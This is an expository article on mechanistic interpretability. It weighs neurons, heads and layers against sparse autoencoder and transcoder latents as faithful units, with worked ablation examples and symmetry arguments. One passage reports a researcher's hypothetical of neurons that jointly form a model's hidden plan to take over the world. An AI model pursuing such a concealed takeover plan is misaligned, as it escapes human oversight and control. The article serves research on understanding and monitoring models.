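# Neurons, heads and layers compared with sparse autoencoder latents as faithful units of interpretation

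## Neurons, heads, layers and learned latents, and the argument about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so its developers can inspect every number in it and still not know how it answers a question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. A common test is to switch the part off and see how the output changes.

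Interpreting a network requires choosing which of its parts to study. The architecture already defines neurons, attention heads and layers. Since 2023 many researchers have instead preferred the latents of sparse autoencoders, units that a second model learns from recordings of the first model's activity. Those who favour the architecture's own parts argue that an experiment on a neuron tests the network directly, while an experiment on a latent tests it through an imperfect copy of its activity. Their opponents reply that a neuron may be a real part of the network and still be the wrong part to study.

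### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it:

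new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. Every block takes its input from it and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

The attention block moves information between token positions, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to each earlier token, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In a sentence that begins "The parents near the car", a head could carry the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

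The MLP works on one position at a time. In most recent language models it is a gated MLP, and its hidden units work as follows. Let x be the MLP's input, a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Hidden unit i has two learned directions, a gate direction and an "up" direction, and the model takes the dot product of x with each, which gives two numbers, gᵢ and uᵢ. It then computes

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)·uᵢ

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. In the Llama and Qwen model families it is SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z itself when z is strongly positive. The number aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. The layer multiplies it by a fixed vector wᵢ, one column of a matrix that engineers call the down projection, and sums over all the neurons:

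MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢ

So a neuron can add only one vector to the residual stream, and its activation determines how much of that vector it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way.

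When gᵢ = 3 and uᵢ = 2, the activation is about 5.7. If gᵢ falls to −3 while uᵢ stays at 2, the activation drops to about −0.3, so the gate has nearly shut the neuron off. When gᵢ = 3 and uᵢ = −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds the reverse of its vector. Strong positive and strong negative activations occur on different inputs and push the residual stream in opposite directions. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two units, a positive pole and a negative pole.

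Some of the older literature uses "neuron" more loosely, for any single coordinate of any activation vector. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter sense, in which a neuron is one hidden value of an MLP layer, taken after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. The term is restricted to these values because the model applies its nonlinearity to each one separately, so nobody can rotate the axes of the hidden layer without changing what the layer computes. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way are called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, because one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons between neurons and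 learned latents had represented neurons by the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are not a privileged basis.

Neurons, heads and layers differ greatly in size, but the network itself computes all of them in its forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output. The term "native unit" covers all three.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers looked beyond neurons, heads and layers because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions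 overlap. This can work if only a few features are present at a time. If networks do this, the features exist, but they lie along combinations of neurons.

A dictionary is a trained module meant to find such directions. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In the case of a sparse autoencoder, the equation for an activation vector x is

x = Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ + b + ε

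Each dⱼ is a learned direction, fⱼ is the amount of it present in x, b is a constant vector, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary leaves out. A latent is one value fⱼ together with its direction dⱼ. The encoder computes fⱼ by subtracting b from x, taking the dot product with a second learned direction, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. The direction dⱼ belongs to the decoder, which adds fⱼdⱼ to the reconstruction of x.

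Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the latent values, so that most latents are zero on any given input. They recorded 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on them. Two features of this procedure matter for the dispute. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the network's own weights, so the dictionary is an addition to a finished model. The training objective also depends only on how accurately and sparsely the latents describe x, not on what later computation does with a direction dⱼ. Bricken and colleagues instead used these downstream effects to check the latents after training.

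A transcoder has the same form with a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ + b + ε

A sparse autoencoder describes a single vector, but not how the network computed it. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the method's limitations, since the field aims to understand mechanisms and a list of directions in activation space is not yet a mechanism. A transcoder instead imitates the computation of an MLP layer. Its equation also resembles the MLP's, since both are sums of fixed vectors multiplied by numbers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski observe that an MLP with all but its strongest activations removed can itself be treated as a narrow transcoder. But a transcoder usually has far more units than the layer it imitates, needs only one input direction per unit where a gated neuron has two, and reproduces the layer's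 output with some error, which the full MLP by definition does not have.

Researchers' preference between neurons and learned latents has reversed twice. The first researchers to look inside deep networks studied neurons, and as late as 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In*, analysed the circuits of an image model neuron by neuron. The best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, comes from the same model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) attribute the later move away from neurons to such mixed responses, and to observations that representations seem to change from layer to layer and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and proposed the sparse autoencoder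 instead. In 2024 others scaled dictionaries up to frontier models and introduced transcoders, and by 2025 researchers were tracing a model's steps as graphs of latents. The return to neurons began that same year, when Ye and colleagues (2025) found that neurons with a simple threshold could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. In 2026 Arora and colleagues reported neuron circuits as small as those built from latents. That October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its standard evidence for superposition. The studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap followed in November.

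### Ablation, and what "faithful" means

Researchers ablate a unit by replacing its value and then running the rest of the model. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. Arora and colleagues use averages in their main experiments. If ablating a neuron makes a model stop preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents", the neuron was contributing to that preference.

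Both schools say they want faithful units, but the literature uses "faithful" for distinct properties. The dispute over neurons and latents is fundamentally about unit faithfulness, which means that a single unit corresponds to a quantity the model itself computes and uses.

Circuit faithfulness belongs to a set of units. A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. To test it they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Write m for the measure of behaviour, for example the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Then, for a circuit C,

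faithfulness of C = (m with only C intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the difference is 4 for the whole model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.3 for the circuit alone. The faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.8. Arora and colleagues also score completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, because ablating it should remove all of the behaviour.

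For dictionaries, faithfulness can also mean how closely they reconstruct activations. Sharkey and colleagues use the word in this sense when they ask whether latents reconstruct activations well enough to be "adequately faithful" to the model. One can measure the reconstruction error directly, or replace the original activation with the dictionary's output and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. These two measures can disagree, so Shabalin and Piotrowski report both.

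Units can be faithful in one sense but not in another. If we describe the hidden values of one MLP layer along a new set of randomly rotated axes, the new axes reconstruct every activation vector without error. All of them together, with the rest of the model intact, make a circuit whose faithfulness is exactly 1. Yet there is no reason to think that any one of them is a quantity the model uses. A neuron's activation, by contrast, is a number the model computes, but a researcher who keeps twenty neurons and ablates the other several hundred thousand may find that no behaviour survives.

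The distinction also resolves an apparent inconsistency in Arora and colleagues. They report neuron circuits that are "equally sparse and faithful" as circuits of latents, and a few lines later they write that "neuron bases are more faithful". The first claim is about circuit faithfulness, which they measured. The second is about the units themselves, and they support it with an argument. The circuit results neither depend on this argument nor prove it.

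### The argument for native units

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The values of neurons, heads and layers are variables of the model's forward pass.
2. An intervention on a system's own variable tests a causal claim about that system.
3. A latent is a variable of a module that researchers added to the finished model. The module leaves an error, it can split or absorb concepts, and what it learns depends on the data used to train it.
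4. An intervention on a latent therefore tests the model and the module together, and a surprising result may be due to either.
5. So native units are more faithful units of interpretation than latents are.

Arora and colleagues state the conclusion outright. Their first reason is that "Learned bases are an imperfect approximation of the original model". They add the practical objection that using dictionaries to follow a model through training takes extra computation, whereas the neurons are available at every stage. Tigges and colleagues make the same contrast when they speak of studying a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy". Cammarata makes it too, regarding a sparse autoencoder as simply a second model.

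Step 1 is true by construction, but it also covers variables that its defenders would not choose as units. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are variables of the forward pass too, and hardly anyone thinks they are good units, because, as noted above, the architecture does not single them out. Arora and colleagues themselves prefer hidden activations to MLP outputs, although the model computes both. Being native is evidently not enough, so the case for neurons must also rely on the privileged basis.

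The part of step 3 that says a latent belongs to an added module is true by definition, but experiments have to show how much the error matters and how badly latents split and absorb. When latents split, a larger dictionary may have separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats where a smaller one had a single latent for cats. In absorption, a latent for words beginning with "e" may stay at zero on "elephant" because a latent for elephants already covers that word. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a defect. A dictionary with negligible error that came out the same on every training run would still be an added module, but step 4 would be a weak argument against it.

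The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. Unit faithfulness requires the model to both compute a quantity and use it, but steps 1 to 4 concern only whether the model computes it.

A neuron is a real part of the network, but the network may compute with patterns across many neurons, and each neuron may take part in several patterns. In that case, ablating one neuron disturbs several patterns at once, and a latent aligned with the right pattern could be closer to the variable the model uses than any single neuron is.

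Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components". They apply this to heads and layers as well as neurons, since attention heads can also be polysemantic and whole layers appear to be too coarse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, adds that a neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has a related worry, reported in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might belong to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Knowing what each neuron does alone would not reveal the plan.

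The reply removes the guarantee that neurons are faithful units but provides none for latents. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They also deliberately chose a fairly weak learning method, because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so they reasoned that it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition, and no better. This sensible precaution makes it plausible that latents are faithful units, but does not demonstrate it.

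Tigges and colleagues, on the other side of the argument, accept that if individual neurons had rarely played identifiable roles, the meaningful units might have been clusters of neurons, or directions and manifolds (curved surfaces) in activation space.

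## What switching off a neuron or a latent does to the model

According to step 4 of the argument for native units, ablating a latent tests the model and the dictionary together. That depends on how researchers do the ablation. If they replace the real activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, the reconstruction error affects the result. If they add that error back, it cancels, and the edit takes the same form as ablating a neuron.

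### Setting a neuron to zero

To ablate a neuron, a researcher lets its layer compute all the hidden values, overwrites one of them with zero, and lets the model finish. This deletes a single term, aᵢ·wᵢ, from the layer's output. Let x now stand for the residual stream just after the layer. The later layers then receive

x′ = x − aᵢ·wᵢ

Zero ablation subtracts aᵢ·wᵢ from x. Both factors come from the model, since training fixed the vector wᵢ and the forward pass on this input produced the number aᵢ. Replacing aᵢ with a dataset average āᵢ instead of zero gives x + (āᵢ − aᵢ)·wᵢ.

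Switching off a neuron does not change the activations of the other neurons in its layer, because each is computed from the layer's input, not from another neuron's output. It may change neurons in later layers and, through them, the model's answer, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure.

### Ablating a latent with and without the error

A sparse autoencoder trained on the same residual stream decomposes x into Σₖ fₖ·dₖ + b + ε, where ε is the reconstruction error. To ablate latent j, a researcher runs the encoder on x, sets fⱼ to zero, and runs the decoder on the remaining values. The researcher then has to decide what to do with ε.

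The simplest procedure is to discard it and pass the decoder's output on in place of x. The later layers then receive

x′ = (Σₖ fₖ·dₖ − fⱼ·dⱼ) + b = x − fⱼ·dⱼ − ε

One way to switch off a latent is to set it to zero and replace the model's activation with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. This removes both the latent's contribution and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. If the model's behaviour changes, either loss may be the cause.

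Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid the problem by treating the error as one more part of the model. They run the dictionary on x, compute both the latents and the error, and then set

x ← Σₖ fₖ·dₖ + b + ε

Before any edit the right-hand side equals x exactly, so inserting the dictionary in this way leaves the model's output as it was. Setting fⱼ to zero then gives

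x′ = (Σₖ fₖ·dₖ − fⱼ·dⱼ) + b + ε = x − fⱼ·dⱼ

The error, the constant b and all the other latents are the same in x and x′, so they cancel when we take the difference. The edit therefore only subtracts one vector from the true activation, however poor the dictionary is.

This works only if ε keeps the value it had before the edit. The error is x minus the reconstruction. If the software recalculated it after the researcher set fⱼ to zero, the error would gain the fⱼ·dⱼ that the reconstruction lost, and their sum would still be x. Marks and colleagues treat ε as a constant for a similar reason when they compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each latent would affect the output. If the error varied with the latents, every latent would have a gradient of zero.

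A small example in two dimensions shows the difference. Let the activation be x = (2.0, 1.5). Two latents are active: latent 1, with direction d₁ = (1, 0) and value 1, and latent 3, with direction d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and value 1.5. Their contributions are (1, 0) and (0.9, 1.2), and b is zero. The reconstruction is therefore (1.9, 1.2), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.3). Suppose the layer also contains a neuron with activation 1.5 that writes the vector (0.6, 0.8).

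| Edit | What the later layers receive | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | (2.0, 1.5) |
| Reconstruction replaces x, nothing ablated | x − ε | (1.9, 1.2) |
| Latent 3 ablated, reconstruction replaces x | x − f₃·d₃ − ε | (1.0, 0) |
| Latent 3 ablated, error kept | x − f₃·d₃ | (1.1, 0.3) |
| Neuron ablated | x − a·w | (1.1, 0.3) |

A later neuron that responds to the second coordinate has an input of 1.5. If the researcher switches off latent 3 and discards the error, that input falls to 0, and latent 3 appears to be its only source. If the researcher keeps the error, 0.3 remains. That fifth of the original input came from something the dictionary missed.

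A researcher who discards the error can partly correct for its absence by using the unablated reconstruction (1.9, 1.2) as the baseline. Comparing it with (1.0, 0) isolates the contribution of latent 3, since the difference is exactly (0.9, 1.2). But both runs then start from an activation that the model did not produce. The later layers are nonlinear, so removing the same vector from a different starting point can have a different effect.

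Several studies keep the reconstruction error in the activation for this reason. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies robot-control models, uses plain reconstruction only to check how good the dictionary is. In its causal tests, it adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the activation. Scaling a set of latents by a factor α then adds (α − 1)·Σ fₖ·dₖ over that set, and α = 0 is the ablation described above. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) rejects direct decoding in an image encoder as naive because it introduces errors across all dimensions that mix with the intended change. *ESSI* (2026), which removes concepts from an image generator, subtracts only the change in the selected latents.

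Reports of latent ablations don't always make clear whether the autoencoder's reconstruction error is kept. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe their intervention as setting a latent to zero and decoding again, which they say is equivalent to subtracting fⱼ·dⱼ once from the residual stream. The two are equivalent only if the reconstruction error is added back to the decoded output.

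### Who computes the coefficient

In the example, ablating the neuron and ablating latent 3 with the error kept produce the same vector, (1.1, 0.3). Everything after that point depends only on the vector and the model's weights, so the two experiments must give identical results. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make the same observation in general terms: when the error stays in, the encoder affects the outcome only through the edit. If F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and ∇F is its gradient with respect to x, then to a first approximation

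effect of ablating latent j ≈ −fⱼ·(dⱼ·∇F)
effect of ablating neuron i ≈ −aᵢ·(wᵢ·∇F)

Both formulas use the model's gradient and differ only in where the coefficient and the direction come from. The approximation is fairly good in practice. Across four model-dictionary pairs, Guo and colleagues found that it correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where there was an effect.

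The model computes the coefficient aᵢ, while fⱼ is computed by the encoder, which is not part of the model. In the example, x extends 2.4 units along d₃, because 0.6·2.0 + 0.8·1.5 = 2.4. The encoder assigns 1.5 of these units to latent 3. Latent 1, whose direction overlaps with d₃, contributes 0.6, and the error contributes the remaining 0.3. Another encoder could divide the same 2.4 differently, and ablating latent 3 would then subtract a longer or shorter vector even though the model is unchanged.

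*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows how much a latent's coefficient matters to the effect of ablating it. Li compared pairs of latents in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by ablating each latent and recording the change in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. To check the method, Li copied each dictionary and kept every decoder direction in place, but shuffled the dictionary's encoder directions and constants among the latents, so that each decoder direction received another latent's coefficients. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though the two latents in each pair had the same decoder direction. All 640 passed when the copies preserved both the directions and the coefficients.

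Li also gives a formula for how far two edits differ at the layer where the researcher makes them. When both directions have length 1, the squared difference between the edits, summed over a set of inputs and divided by the squared size of the first edit, is

1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of coefficients across inputs, and r is the ratio of the lengths of those lists. The difference is zero only if c, ρ and r all equal 1. The formula also applies to a neuron and a latent once we rescale the neuron's vector to length 1. All three numbers are 1 in the worked example, but it contains only one input. Suppose the neuron and the latent write the same direction in the same overall amount (c = r = 1), but their activity agrees only loosely across many inputs (ρ = 0.7). The difference is then 0.6, so ablating the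 neuron is not equivalent to ablating the latent.

Edits that nearly agree at the layer usually have similar effects on the output. Predictions of Li's test results from the formula alone were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 matched pairs in each setting. One exception was a pair that differed by 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on images that Li had not used before.

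A better dictionary does not guarantee correct coefficients. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' directions and the similarity of their activity can vary independently, even when reconstruction is exact. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of dictionaries trained on a toy model whose true features are known, shows that a decoder direction may point exactly at a feature while the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present. Then fⱼ is zero, so ablating the latent subtracts nothing, and the experiment suggests that the model does not use the direction even though it may well depend on it.

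Ablation therefore tests only half of what people usually mean by a latent. Liu and Deng describe the encoder direction as reading from the residual stream and the decoder direction as writing to it, and note that setting a latent to zero tests claims about the writing. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they used only the model's weights to pick latents whose decoder directions should promote a coherent group of tokens. They ablated each latent and measured the change in the logit of the token it should promote most. As a control, they ablated a latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a similar norm but no such coherent group. The predicted latents had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This is good evidence that the decoder directions have the effects predicted from the weights.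 It does not test whether the encoder activates a latent under conditions that match any the model itself applies.

Ablating a neuron, like ablating a latent, tests only the effect of its output. But the model uses the neuron's gate and up directions to set its activation, so a researcher can study the model's own weights to learn when the neuron fires. A latent's encoder weights belong to the autoencoder and explain only when the latent fires.

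A latent's activity can also be a poor guide to its effect. Guo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked latents by the statistical association between their activity and the model's output. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large.

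### What happens to the other latents

We can now run the encoder again on the edited activation (1.1, 0.3). Suppose that its directions equal the decoder directions and that its added constants are −1 for latent 1 and −0.9 for latent 3. On the original x, these weights give the values used above:

latent 1: 2.0 − 1 = 1
latent 3: (0.6·2.0 + 0.8·1.5) − 0.9 = 1.5

On the edited activation they give

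latent 1: 1.1 − 1 = 0.1
latent 3: (0.6·1.1 + 0.8·0.3) − 0.9 = 0

The ablation turned off latent 3, but it also lowered latent 1 from 1 to 0.1. If eₖ is the encoder direction of latent k, subtracting fⱼ·dⱼ from x lowers latent k's value by fⱼ·(eₖ·dⱼ), before the encoder replaces negative results with zero. In the example, this is 1.5·0.6, or 0.9. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) studies these products of encoder and decoder directions and notes that they are asymmetric, so ablating latent 3 may disturb latent 1 far more than ablating latent 1 disturbs latent 3.

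The example exaggerates the problem, because trained encoders can reduce it. If latent 1 had an encoder direction of (1, −0.75) and a constant of 0.125, it would be 1 on both the original and the edited activation, because that direction is perpendicular to d₃. Real dictionaries show signs of this adjustment. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, in a sparse autoencoder trained on text embeddings, the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions averages only 0.57 and is lower for latents with close neighbours. But a dictionary has more latents than the space has dimensions, so a latent's encoder direction generally cannot be perpendicular to the decoder directions of all the others. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also proves that when directions overlap, an encoder that takes a single dot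 product per latent generally cannot compute the exact probability that a feature is present. That proof does not cover TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K largest values and set the rest to zero, because each latent's activity depends on all the others. For the same reason, switching off one of their latents can let a previously inactive one into the top K when the encoder runs again.

Some overlap between directions is unavoidable. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) cite Welch's classical lower bound on the average squared cosine between directions. For 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, this bound gives a typical cosine of about 0.02, far below the 0.6 in the example. Trained dictionaries don't approach this minimum by themselves. Miller and colleagues found the most overlap when they trained without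 a penalty on it, and steadily less as they raised the penalty.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 latents in each of four language models by adding each latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and counting how many latents in a later layer changed. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor of this count was crowding, or how closely a latent's direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours (rank correlation 0.47). In Pythia-70M, measures of the dictionary's geometry barely predicted the count. Later latents can change because their directions overlap with the added one, or because the layers in between have processed it. The count includes both effects, so it doesn't measure overlap separately.

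The latents of one transcoder, like the neurons of one layer, cannot affect each other in this way because they read the MLP's input and write to its output, whereas the latents of a sparse autoencoder read and write the same vector.

The model doesn't run the encoder again after the edit, so whether ablating latent 3 changes latent 1 depends on how the researcher defines latent 1's value. If the value is an entry in a list made before the edit, it stays at 1 only because the researcher decides to keep it there, as in the procedure of Marks and colleagues. If it is instead something measurable in the activation, it has changed, so ablating latent 3 also partially ablates latent 1 and the two latents are not separate controls.

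Defenders of latents can answer that some of this interference comes from the model itself. A later neuron that reads along (1, 0) receives 1.1 instead of 2.0 after the edit, and the same 1.1 if the researcher ablates the neuron that writes (0.6, 0.8). If the model stores features along overlapping directions, removing one will disturb whatever reads the others, whichever kind of unit the researcher switches off.

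### Sums that no single neuron writes

The neuron in the example happened to write exactly the vector that latent 3 stood for. Often no such neuron exists. A latent's encoder reads the whole residual stream at once, so its dot product with x is a total over the token's initial vector (its embedding) and everything that attention blocks and MLPs have added since:

eⱼ·x = eⱼ·(embedding) + Σ eⱼ·(attention outputs) + Σᵢ aᵢ·(eⱼ·wᵢ)

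The last sum runs over the neurons of all the layers up to this point. Suppose that three neurons in different layers each write half a unit of (0.6, 0.8), for the same total of 1.5 units as before. Ablating the neuron in the last of these layers leaves (1.7, 1.1), which still contains two thirds of the total, so a researcher might conclude that the quantity hardly matters. Ablating latent 3 while keeping the error removes the whole total and leaves (1.1, 0.3). The neurons' contributions need not be parallel, since vectors in different directions can add up to one along d₃.

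A researcher could ablate the three neurons together if someone had identified them, but this would differ from ablating the latent. Removing the two earlier neurons changes the input to every layer between them and x, so those layers may write something different. Ablating the latent removes the total only from x onwards. For testing what later layers do with the accumulated information that a subject is plural, ablating the latent is therefore more direct than ablating any neuron.

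This may have mattered in an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. In Pythia-70M, they ablated 55 latents that a person had judged irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance, and its accuracy on the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Ablating 55 neurons lowered agreement with gender only to 73.2% and raised accuracy to 75.5%, even though they had used the balanced data's labels to choose the neurons. The neurons most involved in gender were also useful for identifying the profession. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 latents was as effective at reducing reliance on gender, while ablating 43 neurons did not help.

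The comparison is less favourable to latents than it looks, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" in the looser sense, which includes coordinates of the residual stream. Their result shows that switching off a few latents can remove a widely distributed signal, while switching off a few coordinates cannot. It does not show how well switching off the hidden values of the MLP layers would have worked.

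### What remains of the appeal to the model's own variables

Step 4 is right about ablations that discard the reconstruction error, but wrong about those that keep it. When the error is discarded, the later layers work from an activation that is wrong in ways unrelated to the latent, and the result depends on how good the dictionary is. When the error is kept, the researcher sets the residual stream to x − fⱼ·dⱼ, and the model's own weights compute the rest of the forward pass. The residual stream is a variable of the forward pass, just as a neuron's activation is. If removing fⱼ·dⱼ changes the answer, that is as much a causal fact about the model as any result from ablating a neuron.

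A narrower version of the argument still holds. Ablating a neuron shows what the model would have done if one step of its own computation had returned zero, while ablating a latent shows what it would have done without a certain vector, in an amount set by the encoder. To conclude that the model computes and uses fⱼ, researchers need separate evidence that the encoder divides up the activation as the model does. Neurons also have the advantage that researchers can change one without changing the rest of its layer, which is only approximately possible with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

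Researchers can close this gap by rebuilding the model around the dictionary. Miller and colleagues inserted a TopK autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping directions halfway through Gemma 2 2B, with no error term, so that all information in the residual stream had to pass through its latents. They then fine-tuned the model with the dictionary in place. When they swapped the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in an arithmetic problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer, 624. The latents are the system's own variables, since its forward pass computes their values and uses only them at that point. But because the model was retrained, how well its latents explain the original Gemma depends on how much of the original computation survived the fine-tuning.

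## Heads, layers and the residual stream as units

The coordinates of the residual stream are variables of the forward pass but not good units, so a good unit must meet a further requirement. A symmetry test makes this requirement precise by checking whether the architecture fixes the axes along which the network stores a set of values.

### The symmetry test

Consider a model in which one set of weights produces a vector h and another set takes h as input. We can change the first set to produce a rotated vector Rh and the second set to undo the rotation. If the model's output stays the same on every input, the original axes have no meaning of their own. Two models that compute the same function can then differ in what coordinate 5 contains, and ablating it can have a different effect in each.

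The hidden values of an MLP pass this test, because the nonlinearity that gives them their privileged basis makes the first change impossible. One can still reorder the neurons without changing the MLP's output, or reverse both neuron i's up direction and the vector wᵢ it writes, since (−aᵢ)·(−wᵢ) = aᵢ·wᵢ. Reversing both swaps the neuron's two poles, so the architecture separates the poles but doesn't determine which is positive. One can also double the up direction and halve wᵢ, so comparing the raw activations of two neurons means little without the lengths of their vectors.

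The MLP's output, after the down projection, is a vector in the residual stream, so its axes pass the test only if the stream's axes do. In models such as Llama, each block first passes the stream through RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length or root mean square. The gains do depend on the axes, but one can absorb them into the weight matrices that follow. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses this to show that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the model's function exactly unchanged. Coordinates of the residual stream and of MLP outputs therefore fail the test. This is consistent with the results of Arora and colleagues, who obtained much smaller circuits from hidden values than from MLP outputs.

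Normalisation complicates this a little. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the rest. But Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that one can fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, leaving only the division by length. Gemma 2 is harder because it normalises the MLP's output and applies a gain to each coordinate before adding the result to the stream, according to the model descriptions in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). No weight matrix sits between the normalisation and the sum to absorb that gain, so the symmetry is no longer exact. The axes therefore have some role in the calculation, but this is not evidence that any single coordinate represents anything.

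Training can also make axes matter where the architecture does not. Many developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient. A gradient of (3, 4) therefore produces a step in the direction (1, 1), but if we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step follows the gradient. Plain gradient descent does not depend on the axes in this way. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) reports that two rotated copies of a transformer stay equivalent throughout training with gradient descent but diverge with Adam. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) adds that Adam trains transformers less well after a rotation of the whole parameter space. Adam might therefore align some features with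 residual-stream coordinates. The symmetry test cannot exclude this, because it concerns the function that a finished model computes, not how the model was trained.

Inside an attention head, the model scores an earlier position by comparing a query with a key:

score = (Q·x)·(K·y)

Here x is the head's input at the current position, y is its input at the earlier one, and Q and K are learned matrices. Applying the same rotation to the outputs of both matrices leaves every dot product unchanged. We can also rotate the output of the head's value matrix and undo the rotation in its output matrix, because only the product of the two affects the residual stream. The individual dimensions inside a head therefore fail the test. Llama and many other models allow only some of these rotations for queries and keys, because they encode position by rotating fixed pairs of dimensions, which singles out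 the pairs.

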